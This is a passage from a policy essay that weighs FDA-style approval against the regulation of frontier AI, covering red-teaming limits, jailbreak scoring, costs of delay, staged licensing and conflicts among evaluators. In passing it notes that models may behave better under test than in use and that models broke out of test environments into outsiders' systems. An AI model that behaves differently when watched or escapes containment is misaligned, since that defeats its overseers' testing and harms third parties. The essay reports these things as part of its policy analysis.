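The usual test is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests regulators run on banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a large enough fall in house prices, because their designers hadn't expected one. Red-teamers can likewise check only the dangers they think of. Test results can also mislead if the questions were in the model's training data, or if the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers can supplement red-teaming by studying a model's internal workings or by running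 it in realistic simulated settings, but neither method produces the kind of numbers a drug trial does.

Carpenter and Ezell also warn against regulating too strictly. Someone can always imagine a scenario in which a model ends the world, and that alone can't justify the strictest possible rule.

Two years after their paper, the industry still had no common standard for rating even a fairly narrow problem, the jailbreak, which is a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, adding that governments had no standard for deciding when to act on one. It proposed scoring each technique on four points: how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first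 point. A shared scale might have shortened the dispute over Fable 5, though it would be better if the companies selling the models weren't the main ones writing it.

### Risks that cross borders

A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so one country can protect its citizens by refusing to approve it. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market while West German pharmacies were selling it. An AI model that helps with a cyberattack can harm people anywhere, and an American approval process wouldn't protect Americans from a model released abroad. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot's model could find the same flaws as Fable 5, people could still find them after Fable 5 was taken offline.

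Strict rules in one country might also push laboratories and data centers into others. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter much more for AI than they do for drugs. But they point out that countries don't always compete to have the loosest rules. European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation but moved toward the American standard.

### Developers and the companies downstream

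For now, only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which should make them easy to monitor. Training also takes huge data centers, whose owners could report large runs to a regulator. But better methods may lower the cost, and a small group can already modify a model that someone else has published for download.

Many of the companies that deploy AI models didn't build them. Their choices affect how risky the product is, yet they often lack the expertise or inside information to test it properly. In medicine, doctors and insurers provide a second check after approval, and patients can sue. Regulators also watch banks more closely than anyone watches AI developers. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter.

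Enforcement is incomplete even for drugs. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. Carpenter and Ezell think the two biggest obstacles to approving AI models are enforcement and the lack of tests that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk.

### Could regulators learn their way there?

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for frontier AI. The FDA gained its present powers over time. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale, and the later requirements to show safety and efficacy depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics.

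AI regulation could develop in a similar way. Governments could start with registration, reporting and a database of incidents, and use what they learn to define the product and standardize the tests. Countries could try different rules, although that would make it harder to agree on common ones. Regulators might eventually find early warning signs like the surrogate endpoints used for drugs, though a surrogate can be badly misleading, as it was for torcetrapib.

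Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because some AI disasters might be very hard to recover from. That is an argument for strict rules at the start. Congress passed the FDA laws of 1938 and 1962 only after disasters, and regulation can improve this way only if society can recover from the first disaster.

### The case for borrowing from the FDA

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made the fuller case for approval in *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London. They compared the most advanced models to the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, arguing that the models are at least as complex and more novel. They wanted developers to prove safety at set points before release, regulators to have direct access to the evidence, and monitoring to continue for as long as people use the model. Monitoring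 after approval would address part of the changing-product problem, but the proposal doesn't supply the missing tests.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has the most influence just before a product is released, because a company that wants to sell it has a strong incentive to cooperate. The FDA has much less success after release, and AI companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

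The institute also criticizes AI policymakers for concentrating on harm and rarely asking whether a product works. Regulators can't weigh risks against benefits with evidence only about the risks. But the FDA approves drugs for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. The institute therefore thinks drug-style review suits finished applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, better than it suits the underlying models. For those models, it thinks regulators might learn more from the rules that protect the financial system as a whole.

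That division is sensible, but review of applications won't achieve much unless it is demanding. The FDA already reviews medical AI devices but seldom requires companies to show that the devices improve patients' health.

Stein and Dunlop's *Safe before sale* proposes funding the regulator through compulsory fees on the industry, but AI Now worries that the FDA's fees have made the agency answerable to the companies it reviews. The drug fees introduced in 1992 did pay for the staff who cleared the FDA's backlog, and without similar funding a new AI regulator could develop a backlog of its own.

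### Harm before release

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during tests. The companies had generally meant to keep the models in a controlled environment. A decision about release can't prevent such break-ins, because testing happens before release.

Medical experiments need their own approvals, which a new drug usually faces years before regulators decide whether it can be sold. AI companies need no such approval to start a test. The June 2 order provides for government access to a model shortly before it goes to outside partners. The EU's AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so it is unclear what applies when a test that was supposed to be contained reaches the real world.

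Carpenter and Ezell raised a related problem in 2024. A failed drug can stay on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model or use it unsafely. They asked whether developers should need regulators' approval for some steps in development, such as starting a very large training run, making major changes to a trained model, or running a large data center.

Ethics boards would be an imperfect example because they mainly protect people who have agreed to take part in a study, and the people whose systems the models broke into had not agreed to anything. The recombinant DNA rules of 1976 are a closer match, since they required laboratories to contain their experiments to protect everyone outside.

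## Does the invisible-graveyard argument apply to AI?

The invisible-graveyard argument applies to AI, but much more strongly to halting progress for years than to delaying one model for a few weeks. A short delay probably leads to few deaths, because people can keep using earlier models and new drugs still need years of trials. A long halt could lead to far more if advanced AI would bring large medical gains. Either could still save lives on balance by making a disaster less likely, but nobody has measured how much less likely.

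### Three versions of the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made the bluntest version of this argument in a 2023 essay. He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is still in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) quotes his conclusion that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that such deaths are "a form of murder". He thought AI could fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*.

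Fortune's writer objected that hardly anyone wants to slow AI down in science and medicine, and that AI might end lives as well as save them. The first objection is weaker than it looks because scientists use the same general-purpose models that governments want to review.

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett's suggestion that models should be proven safe like drugs. The article repeats the invisible-graveyard argument about medicine, with beta-blockers as its main example, and adds that a drug treats one disease while a general-purpose model can help to read scans, discover drugs, match patients to trials and protect hospitals from hackers. It concludes that delaying a model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because the delay could slow progress across the whole economy. It gives no estimate of the lives lost.

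In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does give numbers, but for a much more powerful kind of AI, one that could cure every disease and reverse aging. About 170,000 people die each day without it, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In the simplest version, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it raises average life expectancy if

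*(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any chance of catastrophe below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

### What one late model costs

Bostrom's figures are of little use for assessing current models, which can't reverse aging. To estimate the harm from delaying one of them, we have to look at how it would save lives.

In 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi reply that finding a promising molecule is only the first task. Trials would still take years, because patients differ in ways that nobody fully understands. If discovery and laboratory work take four years and trials and review take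 ten, making the first part ten times faster would shorten the total from 14 years to 10.4.

Trials therefore limit how much AI can speed up medicine, but they don't cancel the effect of a delay. If a team finds a drug a month later and the trials take nine years either way, patients also get the drug a month later.

Delaying the model usually delays the drug by much less, though, because the team can keep working with an older model. Suppose the new model lets a team do in five days what takes six with the old one. A team that waits 30 days for the new model then falls five days behind. If its drug turned out to be as important as the treatments in ISIS-2, those five days would lead to about 140 American deaths, at the rate in Whitney and Schneider's central estimate. Only about 6 or 7 in 100 drugs that enter trials get through them, so the average loss for such a candidate would be about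 nine deaths, most of them a decade later.

Many teams use these models, so the total could be larger, but few drugs are as important as those in ISIS-2. The loss would also shrink if drugs had to queue for testing. If a drug would have waited two months for a trial, finding it five days later would not delay the trial. Epstein and Niazi expect trials and approval to become the bottleneck as AI produces more candidates.

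Some uses of AI could save lives much sooner. A hospital could use a better model to read scans within days of its release. But Lunde found that hardly anyone has tested whether patients do better with such software, so there is little evidence of how many lives it saves. Cybersecurity is probably the best example of delay causing harm quickly, because a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them before attackers find them. Out of Control considers it reasonable to give defenders early access to powerful models, which would avoid much of that harm while the public waited.

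They also warn that a model may be useful for only 10 to 15 months, whereas a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. A review as long as a drug's would make every model obsolete before release. But a 30-day review, the longest that the June 2026 executive order envisages, would take up only 7 to 10% of those 10 to 15 months. The company could keep training its next model during the review, so users would always be about a month behind but wouldn't fall further behind with each release.

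Drug regulation may delay new medicines more than AI safety review would. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI models, as it can ground unsafe aircraft. But for medicines and other products that AI helps to create, he worries more about regulators moving too slowly than about their missing a danger. He would let drug companies replace some animal tests and dose studies with AI simulations once the simulations work. Amodei has an interest in both proposals, but the comparison is fair, because cutting a year from drug trials would bring every new drug forward far more than releasing an AI model a month earlier.

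### Who notices a late model?

The medical argument also holds that officials are too cautious because nobody sees the victims of delay. This premise fits AI less well, because users noticed when Fable 5 went offline and Anthropic objected publicly. AI companies are also rich and well organized, and they can warn that China will get ahead.

As with delayed drugs, nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a delayed AI model, and those patients can't lobby. But the companies that want to sell the model push for earlier release, which would help them. Drug companies also push for earlier approval, so this pressure doesn't rule out excessive caution. However, no agency yet has the power to refuse an AI product as the FDA can refuse a drug, so it is too early to assume that AI officials would also be too cautious.

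### Halting progress for years

A halt of several years is different, because the models that companies would have built in the meantime would reach users years late or never. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal in 2026 called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

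At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in those ten years. The delay would account for all of these deaths only if superintelligence would have ended death as soon as it arrived. If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of them, the delay would account for 62 million. Plan A would also leave people with very capable AI while they waited. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes the plan as continuing development until 2035 and then pausing at the level of top human experts. People would therefore lose the benefits that superintelligence could add to those of expert-level AI.

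Bostrom doubts that even AI close to superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments would still have to go through trials and then reach people around the world.

Bostrom also calculates how long it would be worth waiting if safety research steadily reduced the risk. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| How much the risk falls each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
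|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| By 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when the risk falls at an intermediate rate, since waiting achieves nothing if the risk never falls and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If the risk is 50% and never falls, valuing each year 3% less than the one before changes the advice from building superintelligence at once to never building it.

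The calculation probably makes short waits look more harmful than they are. If people have an average of 40 years left and a constant risk of death, one in 40 dies each year. The real rate, based on 170,000 deaths a day, is about one in 130. Using it would lengthen the eight-month wait in the table to several years, even allowing for the population aging in the meantime.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. A government review before release would take place during that pause.

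### How much must review reduce the risk?

A delay for review saves lives on balance if it prevents more deaths than it causes. The break-even point is

*fall in the chance of disaster = lives lost per month of delay × months of delay ÷ deaths in a disaster*

Suppose that delaying a model by a month for review causes 1,000 deaths and that a disaster would kill a million people. The review must then lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points to prevent as many deaths, on average, as the delay causes. The table shows how the required reduction changes under different assumptions. The figures are invented except in the last row, which uses the current number of deaths worldwide and assumes that superintelligence would either prevent all of them or kill everyone.

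| Case | Lives lost per month | Months | Deaths in a disaster | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 1 | 1 million | 0.1 |
| Older models are nearly as good | 100 | 1 | 1 million | 0.01 |
| The new model is far better | 10,000 | 1 | 1 million | 1 |
| Review takes six months | 1,000 | 6 | 1 million | 0.6 |
| A smaller disaster | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
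| Superintelligence | 5.2 million | 1 | 8.2 billion | 0.06 |

A review can't remove more risk than already exists. In the starting case, even a perfect review would cause more deaths than it prevented if the chance of disaster was only one in 10,000. If the review caught half of all dangerous models, the chance would have to be at least one in 500 for it to prevent at least as many deaths as it caused.

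If reviewers also wrongly held back one harmless model in ten for another six months, the delays would cause 600 more deaths on average, and the review would have to lower the risk by 0.16 points instead of 0.1 to make up for them. The calculation also assumes that the review prevents the disaster. If another company released an equally dangerous model two months later, the review might only have postponed it.

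The last row shows that even if superintelligence would end all death, waiting a month would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by as little as about one in 1,600. Some people expect far larger reductions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which racing ahead carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes over, and regulation lowers that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. In Bostrom's simple model, a reduction that large would justify waiting more than 35 years.

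The group chose those figures as an example, and a skeptic might put the whole risk below 1%. But the example shows that even if both sides accept that delay leads to deaths, they disagree about how large the danger is and whether extra time would reduce it.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops the second danger but not the first, so if safety research achieves nothing, a pause only leaves people exposed to existing models for longer.

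In one of Gan's scenarios, where safety research works well, a company does only that research before developing its models on the usual schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

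### People who never agreed to the risk

The risks of a drug fall mostly on the people who take it, and they can refuse. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the attack can harm patients who had no say over the model. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for ignoring consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey for the second claim, though it seems plausible.

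Supporters of speed can reply that people dying of cancer never agreed to wait. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people can wait for a safer one, so any date would go against somebody's interests. Still, most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to delay a benefit. A dying patient who takes an untested drug also accepts the risk for herself, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model exposes everyone to it. The case for a government check is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs, even where the expected deaths are the same.

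### Harm that nobody can undo

Regulators can withdraw a drug when patients start to die, and the survivors benefit from what doctors learned. The AI Futures Project argues that checking for harm afterward doesn't work when a single failure would be permanent. It compares its example risk limit for AI with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The example limit would allow each leading AI company about a 1% chance per month of something much worse. The group considers that limit enormously high, but doubts that companies could easily get below it.

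Advocates of speed answer that deaths from delay are permanent too, and that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Both points are right, but Bostrom's figures already include the deaths from delay. For extinction, the figures count only the deaths of people now alive, not the loss of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the question for future work. Including future people would justify much longer delays, though the answer would then depend on guesses about the very distant future.

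Most AI failures would not be permanent. A company can take a model offline or add a safeguard within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. For failures like these, releasing the model and watching it closely may work about as well as it does for some drugs.

### A review without a settled trial

A drug trial usually ends with a useful answer, but frontier models have no comparable test. *Out of Control* asks what "safe" would mean, who would define it and how long it would take to prove. If nobody can answer these questions, a demand for proof could hold up a model indefinitely.

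But even crude tests can help. Bostrom simulated tests that a dangerous system would often pass. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail only one test in five. The tests still improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4%. In one scenario, the launch came two years earlier on average because good results gave the decision-makers the confidence to stop waiting. As with a drug trial, the tests helped only because the decision depended on the results.

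### Rivals who don't wait

A country that stops developing AI may face a more powerful rival. Delaying a drug doesn't carry this risk, because a disease doesn't get worse when another country sells the drug. Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas, so it slows down as it catches up and takes 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped. The AI Futures Project argues similarly that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American companies slowed down.

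On these assumptions, the leader would keep its position during a review lasting weeks but might lose it during a longer slowdown. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. In the same scenario, a monthly limit on risk made the leading country safer but the world more dangerous, because it slowed the leader most when the follower was about to catch up with very capable AI.

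If both countries agreed to pause, computing power would keep growing, so either could break the agreement more quickly as time passed, and the other would have to watch more closely. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or about 32 months if that cost is halved. The example is invented, but it suggests that a long halt, such as the five-year pause in Plan A, would need much cheaper monitoring as well as goodwill.

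### What happens after a disaster

Avoiding a disaster could also prevent later delays. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that accidents such as Chernobyl led to excessively strict rules on nuclear power, even though nuclear power is about 600 times less deadly than oil for the same amount of electricity. If that is right, poor safety in a few reactors led to many deaths from air pollution, and those victims are as invisible as patients who died waiting for a drug. Strict rules weren't the only obstacle to nuclear power, since American orders for new reactors had collapsed before Chernobyl, partly because of cost.

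AI could face a similar backlash. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that this could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people who want to benefit from AI-driven growth "need to avoid the risks involved". A month's delay that prevented a disaster might therefore also prevent a ban lasting years. That would lower the break-even point.

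Bostrom warns that if governments pause AI development too early and nothing goes wrong, people may refuse to pause later, when it matters more. Badly designed rules could also take up companies' time with paperwork that doesn't reduce the main dangers. IFP tries to avoid both problems by proposing that governments slow down only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, and only once that research crosses a threshold chosen in advance.

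## Which features of medical gatekeeping should AI reviewers copy, and which should they avoid?

AI reviewers should copy the parts of medical review that keep mistakes small and easy to correct, such as staged release and pauses with written conditions for ending them. They should not repeat the same review in several places or judge reviewers by their paperwork. Choosing the reviewers is harder, because the people who know a model best usually work for its developer or hope to be paid by that company. Drug companies have paid for their own ethics review for decades, and nobody has measured whether this makes the review weaker.

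### More review for riskier models

An ethics board holds a full meeting for an experimental drug, but one member can approve a study that collects cheek swabs. AI reviewers could similarly give a small update a quick check and a model with new abilities a full examination. The EU's AI Act roughly does this by placing extra duties on developers of models trained with the most computing power.

Computing power is a crude guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. Reviewers could also consider how a company plans to release the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded, so downloadable models need more testing before release.

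Sorting can itself cause delay, as it did at the veterans' hospital where even exempt studies waited for months. An AI regulator could let developers classify their own minor updates and release them immediately, and the regulator could then check a sample. The checks would matter because many makers of medical software in Britain put their own products in the lowest-risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article on the health-technology news site HTN.

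### Provisional licenses

Drug companies test a new drug on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. AI developers sometimes do something similar by choice. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months while watching for misuse.

Britain may soon build staged release into its rules for medical AI. On September 10, 2026, a commission set up by the country's drug and medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), proposed provisional licenses modeled on "L-plates", the signs that learner drivers put on their cars. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a new model would go into use under close supervision and tight limits, then get a fuller license once it had performed safely in practice.

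HTN adds that the first users could be hospitals and clinics that had shown they were ready to manage AI, and that the maker would gather evidence there for full authorization. The commission, which heard from more than 12,000 people, also wants makers to report declining performance and to be fined if they break the law. The government had not responded when the report came out, so the plan is untested.

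A frontier model could go first to a few thousand vetted users, then to paying customers, and then to everyone. Before each stage, the reviewer would write down which results would stop the next one.

Small release stages can rule out only fairly common harms. If nothing goes wrong in *N* uses, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3 ÷ *N*. A million conversations without a serious incident would still be compatible with a rate of three per million, which would mean 300 incidents a day at 100 million conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that later users behave like the first ones, but vetted partners are much less likely than later users to be criminals.

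The British plan depends on supervision too. A doctor can compare the software's answer with the patient in the room, but nobody does this when the public uses a general-purpose model. Even in hospitals, supervision may be weak. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, warns that a person can remain formally responsible for a decision the software has already made.

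Provisional approval can also last too long, as it has for some cancer drugs, so a provisional AI license should expire on a fixed date unless the developer supplies the missing evidence. Someone outside the company needs to see the results as they come in, because researchers can ignore a stopping rule, as they did in Jesse Gelsinger's trial.

### Pauses, deadlines and appeals

An order to take an AI model offline could follow the form of an FDA clinical hold, with a list of things to fix and the kind of written reasons Anthropic says it never received for Fable 5. The order could also expire after a set time unless an official renewed it.

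Written conditions can be too narrow. If an order names one way around a model's safeguards, the developer can block that technique and leave similar ones working. The reviewer should test variations of it before ending the pause. Officials may also need to keep the details confidential until the developer has fixed the problem, since publishing them would help attackers.

Drug review sped up after Congress gave the FDA deadlines along with fees to pay for more staff. An AI reviewer with a 30-day deadline and too few engineers would probably skip tests. The law should also specify what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, as it did under the 1938 drug law, a company can gain by submitting a file too long to read in time, but if it counts as refusal, a slow agency has little reason to hurry. As a compromise, overdue cases could go to a senior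 official who must decide within a week and publish the reasons.

When a regulator publishes its reasons, outsiders can check its decision. The FDA releases much of the evidence behind its approvals, and the AI Now Institute sees this as a model for AI. It notes that start-ups may fear that disclosure would help bigger rivals. A regulator might therefore publish enough for others to check its conclusions without releasing every company document. The June 2026 executive order takes nearly the opposite approach with its classified hacking tests.

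AI reviewers should not copy the way ethics boards handle appeals. University officials can block a study that their board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected. The researcher can reply to the board or revise the plan, but federal rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone else. AI developers can afford to sue, but they might keep selling a dangerous model during the case, as Upjohn did with its hazardous antibiotic Panalba while it fought the FDA in court. A fast appeal, with the reviewer's pause in force until it ends, would protect the developer from a bad decision without that risk.

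### Reports of harm and monitoring

California and the EU already require reports of serious AI incidents, but companies may not comply, just as most gene therapy researchers didn't comply with their reporting rules before Gelsinger died. Reviewers would also need to use the reports. Arnold Ventures wants ethics boards to look for similar failed studies before approving a new one, and AI reviewers could check incident reports on similar models in the same way.

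Developers will report less if every report brings a penalty. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports of errors and near misses. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish people, except for crimes and accidents. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient with developers who report promptly and punish those who conceal incidents. It would also need to know how much people use each model, because ten incidents among a thousand users is a far higher rate than ten among a billion.

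Monitoring should be part of the plan from the start. The MHRA has been running a program in which companies and regulators test medical AI together. According to the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, controlled tests alone don't reproduce how these products perform in real use.

The program also looked at plans in which a maker describes in advance which updates it expects to make and how it will test them. The regulator then approves the plan instead of each update. The FDA already accepts such plans for medical devices. Under a plan like this, Anthropic could have added its new safeguard to Fable 5 at once but would have needed permission to weaken the existing ones. Such plans remove much of the difficulty of regulating a product that keeps changing, but they can't cover changes nobody foresaw.

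### One review or several?

Hospitals used to review the same trial dozens of times, and the repetition rarely protected patients. An AI developer could face similar repetition from the American and British testing institutes, the European Commission and several American states. The simplest remedy is for each of them to accept the others' test results and ask only its own extra questions. Four British health bodies already run a joint advice service so that developers don't have to follow "four separate compliance tracks", according to *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026).

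A second review is useful if it works differently from the first. Suppose two teams each catch 70% of dangerous models. Together they miss only 9% if their misses are unrelated, but still close to 30% if both run the same script. GAO's undercover test, which fooled one of three ethics boards, shows the risk of relying on a single reviewer.

Central review can also leave gaps in monitoring. GAO spoke to four hospital, university or similar boards that routinely visited their own institutions' research sites. None did so when reviewing a study for another institution, and two said they expected the other institution to check. If AI regulators share one set of tests, they should agree on who monitors the model afterward.

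### Reviewers paid by the companies they review

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay independent evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Commercial ethics boards work on roughly these terms. Their share of investigational drug research nearly doubled between 2012 and 2021, though GAO notes that Covid restrictions at universities may have raised the later figure. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the research that commercial boards reviewed. Both had grown by buying smaller boards.

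Commercial boards are fast. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards often meet at least weekly and pay their members, whereas many university reviewers are volunteers with other jobs. Some people GAO interviewed said private equity had improved staff training.

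A board might go easy on a client. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study. A 2025 *New York Times* investigation, republished by Swissinfo, reported that WCG and Advarra had become part of businesses that sell drug companies many other trial services. Novo Nordisk repeatedly chose WCG, which its parent company partly owned, according to a summary in GTMR's *Private equity* (2025). The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, points to a trial of the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in which an Advarra board approved a disputed secrecy clause.

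These cases show serious conflicts of interest, but they don't show that commercial boards approve worse studies than university boards do. University boards have conflicts too. In a survey that GAO cites, a quarter of the academic board members who reported a conflict had voted on a study it affected.

The pressure would probably be stronger in AI. A commercial ethics board reviews studies for many companies, but an AI evaluator might depend on four or five developers for nearly all its income. It would also need their cooperation to access unreleased models. Fixed payment doesn't solve this, because the developer still chooses whom to hire next time.

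Some boards in GAO's sample forbid members from owning shares in the company that runs the board, keep sales staff out of meetings, or stop investors from seeing study plans. Experts told GAO there was little evidence that such safeguards lead to more ethical decisions. The safeguards also leave the client free to choose its reviewer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in India that tested a stronger remedy. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory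 met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Checking a pollution reading is also easier than checking a judgment about an AI model. Still, it is the best evidence available on this problem. A government could copy the design by collecting fees from developers, choosing the evaluator for each model and having a second team repeat some of the tests. It could also bar evaluators from selling other services to the same developers, much as American law since 2002 has limited what accounting firms can sell to the public companies they audit. One obstacle is that few people outside the leading companies can do this work, and many of them used to work there or would like to.

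### Boards inside the company

A board inside the developer can see a model months before any outsider does. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them had a board that reviewed algorithms. None of the interviewees thought an ordinary ethics board was enough, partly because such boards mainly cover research and don't follow a product after release.

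Five of the eight boards could stop a project: both of those in finance and three of the four in health. The other three could only advise, including the board at the only technology company that had one. In finance, low-risk approvals could be almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. One health board could take more than a year to review software connected to patients' records.

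Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described a conflict between responsible AI and profit. Some said that staff who worked on responsible AI were among the first to lose their jobs, because nobody could show what they had prevented. Almost nobody could say how to judge a board's success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one interviewee suggested judging a board by whether the company avoided being sued. Only the two interviewees in finance reported using outside audits. Others objected that nobody had defined what makes a good audit, or that company lawyers could keep the results secret.

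Hadley and colleagues conclude that these boards are among the more effective ways for an organization to govern its AI. That conclusion rests on the opinions of 17 people, some of whom the researchers met at a conference on fairness in AI. The contrast between industries is more interesting, because boards usually had real power in finance and health, which already had strict outside regulation. Outside rules may give internal boards their authority, though the evidence from so few interviews is only suggestive.

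Internal boards would be most useful before release, because models have already broken into other people's systems during pre-release tests. NIH's rules for recombinant DNA rely on a safety committee at each institution, with at least two members from outside it. AI developers could set up similar committees to approve dangerous tests and check that the test environment is cut off from the internet. The committee should be able to stop a test by itself, and a regulator should be told whenever management overrules it. Without these safeguards, the committee may mainly help the company look responsible.

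### Stanford's review

Most AI research falls outside ordinary ethics review, even at universities. Under federal rules, review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. A board can therefore examine the risks to people who test a surveillance tool, but not the risk that a government will use it against dissidents.

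In 2020 Stanford created a separate review to fill this gap. Researchers who want money from its AI institute write a page or more on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. At least two professors from different fields comment on each proposal, and the institute releases the money only after the review, which usually takes one to two weeks.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that the first year of review covered 41 proposals. Reviewers asked for a further response on all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones. They eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the small projects, they raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned.

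The reviews changed some projects more than others. One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work and had promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of questions, it agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper it published. Those explanations wouldn't stop an employer from misusing the device. Later, researchers planned software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The examples in the application form helped them see that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked for more help, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The reviewers then began to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

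Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. With so few replies, the true share could be from 37% to 77%. All the respondents said they would go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals passed the first time would do so only if required. In interviews, only four of 16 people could name a concrete change they had made, while six others expected changes later. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied because they liked the idea of the review.

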